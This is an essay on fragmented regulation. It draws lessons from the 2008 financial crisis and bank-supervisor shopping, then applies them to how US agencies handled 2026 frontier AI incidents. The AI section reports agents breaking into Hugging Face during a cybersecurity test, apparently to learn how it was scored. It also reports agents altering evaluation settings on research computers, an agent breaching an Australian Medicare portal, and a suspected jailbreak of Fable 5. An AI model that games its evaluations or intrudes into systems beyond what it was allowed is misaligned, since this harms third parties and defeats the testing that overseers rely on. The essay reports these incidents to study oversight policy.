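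Compulsory supervision did not necessarily work better. Citigroup had a federal charter, bank regulators and on-site examiners, and it still needed a government rescue. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the New York Fed and other regulators could have restrained it but did not. Voluntary supervision probably weakened the SEC, but nobody can tell from Bear Stearns alone how much difference a statute would have made.

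### The dissents and the experience of other countries

None of the Commission's four Republican appointees signed its report. Three of them argued in a joint dissent that "Not everything that went wrong during the financial crisis caused the crisis" (quoted in PropertyCasualty360, 2011). They pointed out that Britain, Spain and Ireland also had housing bubbles, and that large financial firms failed in several European countries under quite different regulators.

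Britain is the hardest case for critics of divided regulation to explain, because it had put banks, insurers and securities firms under a single regulator, the Financial Services Authority. Depositors still queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock in 2007, and the government had to rescue some of the country's biggest banks in 2008. Canada also had one federal regulator for the soundness of banks and insurers, and none of its big banks failed. Both systems were fairly unified, so the number of regulators can't explain why the two countries fared so differently.

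Alan Greenspan, who led the Federal Reserve until 2006, argued in *Testimony of Alan Greenspan* (2010) that the crisis had international roots going back to 1989. In his account, the end of communism led to a surge of global saving, which lowered long-term interest rates and pushed up house prices in many countries. Peter Wallison, the fourth Republican appointee, blamed American policies that promoted home ownership. He wrote that the Commission had found no evidence that credit default swaps contributed significantly to the crisis, and that AIG was the only firm known to have failed because of them. Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, also stressed AIG's losses from securities lending and thought the company had needed better risk management rather than another regulator.

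These are good arguments against the idea that divided regulation caused the crisis, since a country could have a housing bubble and failing banks under almost any regulatory arrangement. They are much weaker against the narrower claim that divided regulation leaves particular risks unsupervised. Wallison may be right that AIG was a special case, but the government still committed $182.3 billion to the company. Better risk management would certainly have helped AIG, but nobody outside the company was in a position to insist on it.

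### Four predictions

Three failures picked because they were failures cannot show how often divided oversight goes wrong. They do suggest what to look for in AI.

The first prediction is that a risk outside every regulator's mandate will grow. AIG built up most of its swaps in about three years, and it had a strong incentive to sell more because they required no capital. Such growth does not always end in disaster. Hedge funds also operated largely without federal supervision, and although many closed in 2008, none needed a rescue like AIG's. For frontier AI, the prediction would be wrong if developers voluntarily kept the dangers of training and internal use small.

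Agencies will also leave powers unused until the harm is obvious. Fragmentation explains less of this delay than it may seem to, because the Federal Reserve waited even though it was the only body that could write lending rules for the whole mortgage market. The best evidence against this prediction would be an agency that responded to an early warning by using a power it already had on an AI developer, before the public knew of any damage.

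The third prediction is that voluntary schemes will fail under stress. It has the weakest evidence, because that evidence comes from one programme and compulsory supervision also failed at Citigroup in the same year. Developers' voluntary commitments have hardly been tested if they only require what the companies would do anyway. They would be better tested if keeping a promise meant delaying a valuable model while a competitor released one.

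The last of the four predictions is that information will not reach the agency that could act on it. It is the best documented, because GAO could reconstruct who told whom about AIG, and when. The OTS had signed information-sharing agreements and held regular meetings with other supervisors, but each of them passed on, at most, what seemed relevant to its own part of the company. In an AI incident, the useful measure is how long a warning takes to get from the first people who notice a problem to an official with the power to stop it.

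## What existing agencies did about the AI incidents of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks. Over the next eight months, the federal government asked developers to submit models for testing, forced Anthropic to switch off two newer models, accepted voluntary promises and subpoenaed two companies. California sued OpenAI. These events are a first test of the four predictions drawn from 2008.

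### The powers available beforehand

The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, had already listed the government's powers in a 2024 memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. The memorandum covers any power that might help officials track or license AI chips, the training of frontier models or their release, including some that officials would probably never use. The table shows its six highest-ranked groups of powers.

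| Power | What it could do to a frontier developer | Estimate in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Demand information about training, security and test results | Already in use; further use reasonably likely |
| Export controls | Require a licence before technology goes to foreigners | New uses likely in the near future |
| Emergency economic powers | Restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency | Already in use, for checks on foreign customers of cloud companies |
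| Conditions on federal money | Require safety practices from contractors and grant recipients | Reasonably likely |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | Punish unfair or deceptive practices; demand confidential business information | Somewhat likely to help track development, unlikely to serve as licensing |
| Review of foreign investment | Block a foreign purchase of a developer | Unlikely to apply directly to models |

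Most of these powers depend on facts such as a foreign user, a federal contract or a misled consumer, rather than on how dangerous a model is. The memorandum's short answer to whether they could together provide full oversight was "no".

The Defense Production Act came closest to giving the government a general power to demand information from AI developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order used it to make developers report their training runs, their security measures and the results of attempts to make their models misbehave. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and Congress had last renewed the Act only until September 2025. By the time the incidents began, the government had stopped using this power, which the memorandum had ranked first. It relied mainly on export controls and the FTC instead.

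### A request for testing

Mythos partly changed the administration's mind about frontier AI. Bullock recounts that officials had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks, but that after April some considered requiring a licence before release, as the FDA does for drugs. An early draft of an executive order included a mandatory 90-day review. According to The Next Web, Trump rejected that draft on May 21 and cancelled a signing ceremony because he feared it "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

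He signed a weaker order on June 2. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model counts. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

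A developer can decline at every step, and the order states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme could miss dangerous models if a major developer refused to take part, if the NSA defined covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days were too short to find the problem. The classified tests also concern only cyberattacks, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens might not qualify as a covered model.

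The obvious body to run the tests was CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Its parent agency already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after release. But CAISI is not a regulator and can't compel a company to provide a model. It is also small. For 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, Congress allowed it up to $10 million, a tenth of what the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorized each year.

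The June order left CAISI without the central role. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that the order split the work among several national security bodies, reportedly because some officials wanted the work to stay with the traditional security agencies. The NSA knows a lot about cyberattacks, so there was a good case for involving it. But its tests are secret, and it both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It suggests that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, should check the assessments.

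The order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear who would pay for parts of it. The administration finished the voluntary framework at the start of August, about four months after the Mythos announcement. An official confirmed this on August 3 but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

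### The order against Fable 5

By then the government had already tried a much less voluntary measure, a directive to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic had released the model, which is in the same class as Mythos, the week after Trump signed the June order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that it worked for weeks before the release with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards.

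On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals in any country, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass the model's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them too. Commerce has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the department had found something worse.

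At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House before the bureau restricted the model, as The Wall Street Journal had reported. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether the bureau had done that evaluation, he said this was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce. So within two weeks of an executive order that gave the NSA the job of judging which models are dangerous, the bureau had restricted one, apparently relying on CAISI for the technical assessment.

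The legal tool was an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The 2024 memorandum had highlighted these letters because they take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule usually needs. In 2022 Commerce sent one to the chipmaker Nvidia to control sales of certain chips to China and Russia. Unlike exported chips, which physically leave the country, Fable stayed on its servers and foreigners sent it questions.

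It is doubtful whether answering those questions counts as exporting the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a company can "export" technology to a foreigner inside the United States, but only by releasing the technology itself. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights or code. Commerce has also treated cloud computing as a service that its export rules don't cover, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

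Commerce's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If this lets the rival copy much of what the model can do, access to the model does give away some of the technology. But companies are allowed to show foreigners in the United States the machine-readable version of a program, even though a patient engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, yet it covered foreigners from every country.

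Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more generous, calling the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Commerce might have had a stronger legal basis if the administration had not rescinded a Biden-era rule in May 2025 that would have put model weights on the list of controlled exports.

The dispute ended through negotiation. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 Commerce let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and customers regained access the next day. The company Legion Legaltech had sued over the order on June 23, but the dispute ended so quickly that the court may have had nothing left to decide.

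### Speed and due process

A supporter of existing powers could reasonably call this a success. Commerce thought a model was dangerous and got it offline the same day. Few regulators could have done better with a statute written for the purpose. The government also secured lasting commitments in the negotiations. GovConWire lists four by Anthropic, including earlier access for government testers and fast notice of significant jailbreaks.

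The threat may also strengthen the voluntary framework. When a congressman asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the June order. A developer deciding whether to offer the NSA 30 days of access has to take that threat seriously, whatever the order says about licensing.

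But Commerce's quick action was right only if Fable was dangerous, and the process gave the department little chance to discover a mistake. Kessler said the order had no interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications, did not have to approve it. Anthropic had no chance to respond or fix the problem first, and the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, the Miami Herald reported. Customers around the world lost access to the models for 18 days over evidence that Anthropic says it received only verbally.

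The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) recommends written notice, a chance to respond and fix the fault, set deadlines and a right of appeal. These requirements would slow the government somewhat, though an emergency exception like the one in the FRONTIER Act could prevent delays in urgent cases. The center also worries that a company may disclose fewer weaknesses if it expects the government to respond with a recall. Supervision depends heavily on firms volunteering bad news, so losing those disclosures could hurt the government more than an 18-day shutdown helped it.

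The power also has odd limits. Anthropic's American employees could legally have kept using Fable, even to help build the next model. That exception makes sense in a law about foreigners, but much less sense if the danger came from the model itself. According to the memorandum, export rules also generally don't cover software that a company has published without restrictions. A developer that posted a dangerous model's weights online for anyone to copy might therefore be harder to stop than one that kept them on its own servers.

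### Agents that broke into other companies

The summer's incidents had little to do with foreign customers. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents were communicating with one another, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

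OpenAI was also a victim. On July 19, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers and changed the settings of an evaluation, according to the company's account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

Other developers had similar trouble. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organizations' systems without permission during evaluations, and says Meta also disclosed an incident. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

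No federal agency was entitled to prompt notice of these incidents. A bank that discovered its trading software had broken into another bank would have to explain the breach to its existing supervisor. OpenAI had no such supervisor, and California's reporting rule did not apply because nobody was hurt. The public learned some details of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI and METR published accounts of it. An outside evaluator can study agents' reasoning only if the developer shares the records.

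*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, some people inside OpenAI may have foreseen the trouble well before July, but the company had no duty to pass their warnings to anyone in government.

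The delay is clearest in the breach of a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. An OpenAI agent got into the portal in June, and the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026).

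A three-month wait would matter far more after a serious breach. Until officials know about an intrusion, they can't change passwords, look for missing data or warn patients. No American law on frontier AI gave Australia a right to be told. The 72-hour reporting deadlines in New York and Illinois were not yet in force. Even if they had been, they would have applied only if the breach met the definition of a serious incident, and the report would have gone to state officials rather than the Australian government.

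### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

The FTC began investigating in the summer, but the public learned of it only in October. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reports that the FTC wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

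The 2024 memorandum described the FTC as somewhat likely to help track AI development in roughly this way, though it found little sign at the time that the agency wanted a larger role in AI safety. A subpoena gives the FTC a legal right to internal documents about safety failures. So far as the public record shows, no other federal body obtained such a right in 2026 without a company's consent.

Turning those documents into a case is harder. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit this test well, because the immediate victim was a company and the injury to its users is uncertain. The agency could argue that reckless testing makes future injuries likely.

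Deception may be easier to prove. If a developer tells customers that it isolates its agents during tests but doesn't, the FTC could argue that it misled them. State law helps because the FTC can check the promises in a developer's published safety framework against its internal documents.

The FTC's record on data security shows what it might achieve with AI. It had no general statute on computer security, so it treated careless handling of customers' data as an unfair practice and sued companies one at a time. Most cases ended in settlements that required better security and outside audits, and in several the company had to delete models built on illegally collected data. The FTC could try to get similar terms from a frontier developer. But the audits would begin only after a failure and an investigation, and would apply only to the company that settled. Anthropic has said that the investigation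 could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, about four months after the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026) that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate protection. The complaint seeks an injunction, penalties and abatement, the traditional remedy for a public nuisance. An injunction could change how OpenAI tests its agents, a change no federal agency had the power to order directly.

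Four months is fairly quick for a lawsuit of this size, but OpenAI can contest every step. A judge will also have to decide what counts as adequate protection without a statute that defines it, much as courts had to do with cryptocurrency.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which also train large models, did not sign.

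Mascellino describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. Independent members of the company's board should oversee everyone involved and make sure problems get fixed.

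Banks use a similar structure, with separate staff to take risks, check them and audit the checks. This would improve on a company where executives can dismiss a warning, provided the outside auditor is competent and the board listens. The accord also covers training, which export controls and vendor rules do not regulate well.

Under the accord, auditors' reports go to the company's own directors. In a bank, a government examiner can also read the auditor's report and ask what the board did about it. Even the SEC's voluntary programme for investment banks put government examiners inside the firms. The accord creates no legal requirements, although it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

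Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board could make the accord more like supervision if it could see and publish the auditors' findings. Without staff or a right to documents, it would know only what the companies chose to tell it.

### How the predictions fared

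The table compares the government's response to each event. Each delay is counted from the date of the event, because outsiders rarely know when a company's staff first noticed a problem.

| Event | Body with power | Power used | Delay | What no one could require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Commerce, over foreign access | None; the President asked for voluntary testing | Two months to the order, four to a finished framework | Testing before release |
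| Suspected jailbreak of Fable 5, June | Commerce, over foreign access | Export-control letter | Days after release | That Commerce hear the company first |
| Medicare breach, June | FTC, arguably | Subpoenas about safety incidents in general | Three months before Australia knew | Prompt notice to Australia under American AI law |
| Hugging Face attack, July | FTC, arguably; California's attorney general | The same subpoenas; a lawsuit | Four months to the lawsuit | A prompt report, or an inspection of OpenAI's tests |
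| Run of incidents disclosed by September | No body with general power over developers | None; six companies signed the accord | Up to four months | Compliance with the accord |

The incidents support the prediction that a risk outside every regulator's mandate would grow, but less firmly than the list of them suggests. Within a few months, agents at several companies broke out of tests, and one attack involved hundreds of agents. Left to act voluntarily, the companies did not keep the dangers of internal use small. But no good count exists for earlier years, and some of the increase may come from developers looking harder and disclosing more. The known damage is also far smaller than AIG's losses.

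The Fable order is strong evidence against the second prediction, that agencies leave their powers unused until the harm is obvious. Commerce used an existing power on a developer before the public knew of any damage. Commerce took days to stretch its export power beyond what many lawyers thought it covered, whereas the Federal Reserve took 14 years to use its mortgage power fully.

One order doesn't show that Commerce is a vigilant supervisor, however. S&P Global reports that, as of July, the same bureau had added no entities to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, while asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. The order targeted a famous product that had just gone on sale. The agents that misbehaved inside companies in May and June drew no comparable federal response at the time, largely because no official was in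 a position to notice them. A milder version of the prediction may still be right for risks that officials can't see.

Voluntary schemes have not yet been tested under stress. The accord is about two months old, and no signatory is known to have had to choose between keeping its promise and releasing a valuable model before a competitor. The June framework is only slightly older, and its terms are secret. Anthropic let the government test Fable before release, and the cooperation broke down because the government overrode it, not because the company withdrew. CEPA, a think tank on European and American policy, argues that voluntary frameworks may need some coercive power behind them. The difficulty is making the threat credible without punishing companies that cooperate.

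The Medicare breach supports the prediction about information, and so do the ignored warnings at OpenAI, if the New York Times report is right. The Fable case fits the prediction less well. There, a concern very quickly reached an official with the power to act, perhaps because a large company had raised it at the White House, a route that ordinary staff at a developer don't have.

Communication also failed at a different point than in 2008, when the failure was between AIG's supervisors. In the Medicare case the information stayed with the developer, so the Australian government would not have learned anything in June even if the NSA, the FTC and Commerce had communicated better with each other.

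## Whether firms end up with the most lenient supervisor

When several agencies can supervise the same kind of firm, critics expect firms to end up with the most lenient one. This assumes that agencies apply the same rule differently and that firms move to whichever agency applies it most leniently. If firms didn't move, a lenient agency would affect only those it already supervised. American banking provides good evidence that agencies differ, but more mixed evidence that banks move because of it.

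### The same bank under two examiners

Comparing the ratings that each agency gives its own banks would do little to show which agency is more lenient. Banks choose their charters, so a cautious bank might prefer one agency and a reckless bank another. The ratings would then differ even if the examiners had identical standards.

The Riegle Act of 1994, which was meant to reduce paperwork, happened to create a much better test. Until then, both state and federal examiners had examined many state-chartered banks in the same year. The Act let them alternate, with the state conducting one examination and the FDIC or the Federal Reserve conducting the next 12 or 18 months later, depending on the bank's size. The schedule determines which examiners come, regardless of the bank's health, so if federal examiners consistently give the same bank worse marks, the difference must come from the examiners.

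In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation to compare about 45,000 examinations of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. Each examination ends with a confidential rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious danger), which affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it can open branches or merge.

Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades and state examiners 38 percent. For downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, where regulators begin to worry, the federal share was 69 percent. The average difference between federal and state ratings was only about a tenth of a point, but ratings seldom change, so this is roughly a third of the normal variation in one bank's rating over time. The gap was widest in management ratings, which depend most on the examiner's judgment. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, so a typical bank's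 rating fell after a federal visit and partly recovered after the next state one.

After a federal examination, banks also held slightly more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits, though their lending did not measurably slow. Some of these changes began up to six months before the federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks were preparing for a stricter examination. If so, the ratings understate the gap between the two sets of standards.

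Strict examiners could have been too harsh, so Agarwal and colleagues also checked which banks later got into trouble. Banks were more likely to become "problem banks", rated 4 or 5, if federal examiners had marked them down more heavily than state examiners had. A one-standard-deviation increase in that gap was associated with a 40 percent higher likelihood. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures, and their banks were slower to repay the federal rescue money of 2008. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that federal examiners were just too harsh, though they don't show that leniency caused the failures.

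The best explanation seems to be that state officials worried about their local economies. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings was about 50 percent wider. State examiners were therefore most lenient when banks were most likely to be in danger. Training and experience also mattered, since the gap was narrower in states that spent a larger share of their budget on training or had more veteran examiners.

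The study found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. Ratings were stricter in the states where more examiners later took jobs in finance, perhaps because those examiners were more able.

Alternating examiners weakened supervision even for banks that never considered switching supervisors. When banks went from having both examiners every year to having one at a time, their ratings improved compared with those of similar national banks and thrifts, whose supervision had not changed. This was probably because the stricter examiner was there half as often, rather than because the banks had become safer.

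### The state supervisors' reply

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012) answered an early draft of the study with an indignant letter. It objected that the draft's main anecdote, the failure of Washington Mutual, had nothing to do with the states, because Washington Mutual was a federally chartered thrift. It also objected to the suggestion that banks had captured their state supervisors. Both objections were fair. In the 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues had offered capture as a partial explanation, reasoning that banks pay fees for state examinations but not for those by the FDIC or the Federal Reserve. They dropped that explanation from the later version.

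The letter's main argument was that the study misunderstood how examiners work. According to the letter, state and federal staff talk constantly, often visit banks together and usually agree on the rating, so the "lead" agency only manages the process. Esther George, a Federal Reserve Bank president, told Rehm much the same in *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, describing the difference as largely a matter of whose letterhead the report is on.

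Close cooperation between the agencies is a good reason to expect a small gap, but it can't explain why there is one. If they settled every rating together, the ratings wouldn't depend on whose turn it was to examine the bank. California's banking commissioner, Bill Haraf, told Rehm that a bank's condition can change in the 12 to 18 months between visits, but over 15 years it should have worsened before state visits about as often as before federal ones.

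CSBS made a stronger argument when it said that a harsher rating isn't always the right one, and that local examiners may know that a bank in a troubled region is sounder than it looks. The later figures on problem banks only partly answer this, because they are averages. CSBS also pointed out that federal agencies had never classed any of the largest rescued banks as a problem. The rotation study provides no evidence about those banks, because it covers only banks rated 1 or 2 at their previous examination, most of them small. Federal examiners were tougher than the states on community banks, but nobody has shown that they were also tough on the largest banks, such as Citigroup.

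### Countrywide and the fees

In 2007 Countrywide, then the largest mortgage lender in the United States, changed its charter to become a thrift, which put it under the OTS, the agency that also oversaw AIG. Agarwal and colleagues, citing the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, give two reasons for the move. The OCC, which supervised Countrywide's bank, was looking more closely at how the company valued houses. The Federal Reserve, which oversaw the parent company, had voiced doubts about loans that let borrowers pay less than the interest due, so that their debt grew.

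Countrywide is the best-known example of a firm shopping for a supervisor, but its change of supervisor explains little of its collapse. Countrywide had made many of its worst loans under its previous supervisors, and Bank of America agreed to buy the struggling lender in January 2008, less than a year after the change.

An agency could also have a financial reason to welcome such a firm. The OTS was funded by fees from the thrifts it supervised, and a Senate investigation found that Washington Mutual provided 12 to 15 percent of its revenue. The OCC and most state banking departments also charge the banks they oversee. *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen 2005) reports that the OCC lost fees worth 2 percent of its budget when Chase Manhattan took a state charter in 1995. When Chase's successor, JPMorgan Chase, returned to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department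 lost 27 percent of its revenue. An official who expected to lose a quarter of the agency's budget might well hesitate to confront the bank that paid it.

There is less evidence that officials did hesitate. State examiners were more lenient with larger banks, which pay higher fees, but those banks also employ more local people and are harder to examine. Amit Seru, who co-wrote the rotation study, told Rehm that he had no conclusive evidence that states went easy on banks to protect their own budgets.

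### What happened to banks that switched

Rosen found that only about one bank in ten changed federal supervisor between 1977 and 2003, with 2,298 changes in all, or about 85 a year. A third of the changes followed mergers, when two banks with different supervisors had to choose one. Other banks switched to get lower fees, a simpler structure or permission to sell insurance. The Richmond Fed reports that most switches since the financial crisis have been by small banks moving to state charters, partly because state officials are easier to reach.

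Rosen found that banks did not fail more often after switching supervisors, which suggests that they didn't switch mainly to take more risk. About 1.5 percent failed within five years, compared with the 1.8 percent predicted from their accounts, a difference small enough to be chance. Banks that switched after 1991 also became more profitable, with their return on assets rising by about a fifth within five years relative to similar banks that stayed.

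Rosen's explanation is that agencies specialize, so a bank with a new strategy may do better under examiners who understand it. His earlier paper, *Is Three a Crowd?* (2003), also found evidence that switching let banks escape examiners who wanted a "quiet life", meaning as little work as possible. Such an examiner may block a sensible change because it would be tiresome to assess, and competition between agencies is healthy when it lets the bank move to another one.

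But Rosen's data stop before the financial crisis, and few banks failed in the years after 1991. Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, studied examinations from 1993 to 2012 and found more reason for concern. Among national banks with a mediocre rating of 3, about two thirds of those that switched to a state charter got a better rating at the next examination, compared with about a third of those that kept their charter.

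The banks that switched might already have been healthier, since agencies are supposed to turn away weak applicants. To separate the effect of switching from the quality of the bank, Rezende used differences in fees, which give banks a reason to switch that is unrelated to their soundness. He estimated that switching cut a typical national bank's chance of a rating of 3 or worse from 12 percent to almost zero. That estimate depends heavily on the assumptions of his statistical model. A simpler method, which doesn't correct for which banks choose to switch, gives a fall of about seven percentage points.

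Banks gained from switching in both directions, from national to state charters and from state to national. If they gained only by moving to the more lenient agency, one direction should have hurt them. This suggests that agencies are generous to newcomers, perhaps to win their fees or because they don't yet know them. Silverton Bank moved to the OCC in 2007 with a rating of 2. The OCC did not fully examine it until June 2008, 17 months after its last full examination, and then gave it a 5. The bank failed in 2009.

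Colonial Bank looks more like a case of deliberate shopping for a lenient supervisor. It changed supervisors in 1997, 2003 and 2008. The last time, it left the OCC while the OCC was preparing to downgrade it, and it failed in 2009. Rezende found that banks that had switched supervisors in the previous four years were about 2.7 times as likely to fail in a given year as other banks with the same ratings. He argues that a good rating meant less at a bank that had recently switched, but does not claim that switching caused the failures.

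Both sets of findings can be right, since most switches were probably harmless and a minority hid trouble just before a crisis exposed it. In 2009 regulators agreed that agencies should reject banks with serious enforcement problems and that a bank's old rating should carry over to its new agency. Congress added further restrictions in the Dodd-Frank Act. These remedies are sensible because they stop the dangerous switches but still let a sound bank leave a lazy examiner.

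### When the OTS closed

The Dodd-Frank Act also abolished the OTS, which closed in 2011, and its thrifts passed to other agencies. The closure is a useful test of strict supervision because the thrifts did not choose their new supervisors. It was also large, affecting ten percent of American deposit-taking institutions according to an early version of *The death of a regulator*.

Granja and Leuz, in *The Death of a Regulator*, found that the new supervisors were stricter and that the former OTS banks increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10 percent on average. Bankers often warn that strictness reduces lending, since a bank that has to admit its losses has less capital to lend against. The increase came mostly from banks that already had plenty of capital, and especially from those that changed how they were managed after the new examiners arrived.

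A stricter examiner may therefore help a bank by making it fix bad habits, such as careless checks on borrowers. The gain depended on having capital to spare, so strictness may not help a weak bank. But the finding weakens the assumption behind much of the debate that a firm always does best under the most lenient supervisor, and it suggests that managers who seek out such a supervisor may end up worse off.

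### A frontier developer's choice of auditor

A frontier developer has no charter to exchange for one with a more lenient supervisor. Moving its headquarters to Texas would not help much either, because New York's rules would still apply when it sold to New Yorkers.

A developer can, however, choose who does the yearly audit that Illinois will require. The law does not stop it from talking to several auditors, hiring the one it expects to be most lenient, and replacing that auditor a year later.

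Credit-rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely they are to be repaid, work under a similar arrangement. Investors originally paid for the grades. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies and banks that sell the bonds, for corporate bond ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' grades for the same bonds. Moody's grades were higher on average while it alone charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its grades rose and the difference disappeared.

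The incentive became much stronger with mortgage securities. A handful of banks issued most of them, so each bank was a valuable customer. A bank could show a planned security to several rating agencies, hear roughly what grade each would give, and pay only the one it chose. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded. Bad models of house prices were part of the cause, but an agency with a more cautious model would have lost business to its rivals.

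The table compares the rating agencies with the two kinds of private checker proposed for AI.

| | Who chooses the checker | What the checker judges | How payment could affect the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating agency, before 2008 | The issuer | Whether investors will be repaid | The agency often earned its full fee only if the issuer used its grade |
| Auditor under the Illinois law | The developer | Whether the developer substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and disclosure | The fee can't depend on the result, but next year's contract can |
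| IVO under the FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a list of licensed bodies | Whether the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | The developer can favour the licensed body it finds easiest |

The ban on fees that depend on the result addresses only the most obvious incentive for leniency. Suppose a developer's framework promises a safety test before staff use any new model, and the auditor finds that staff used one for two weeks before the test. A strict auditor would report a serious failure, while a more lenient one would mention the delay and conclude that the developer had "substantially" complied. Both would collect the same fee that year, but the developer may rehire only the lenient one.

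Only a handful of companies are likely to need such an audit, so each would be a very valuable client. An auditor with five equal clients would lose a fifth of its audit income if one left, close to the share that New York's banking department lost when JPMorgan Chase left. Lenient bond ratings embarrassed the rating agencies when borrowers defaulted, but a lenient AI audit might never come to light, because most weaknesses in a developer's safeguards won't lead to a disaster that the public can trace back to the audit.

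However, the Illinois auditor has less room to be lenient than a rating agency did. Whether a company ran a test before a certain date is a question of fact, and a false answer could embarrass the auditor if the company's records came out in court. Shopping for a lenient auditor matters most when a developer has made precise promises and broken them, because even a strict auditor would have to pass a vague framework.

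### Whether a federal licence would help

An IVO would have to judge whether a model is safe enough, which leaves far more to its discretion. The rotation study found that the gap between examiners was widest in their ratings of management, which depend most on judgment. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree about whether a model's benefits to medicine outweigh a small chance that it helps someone build a weapon. A developer would therefore have a strong incentive to find out which IVO was more likely to approve its model.

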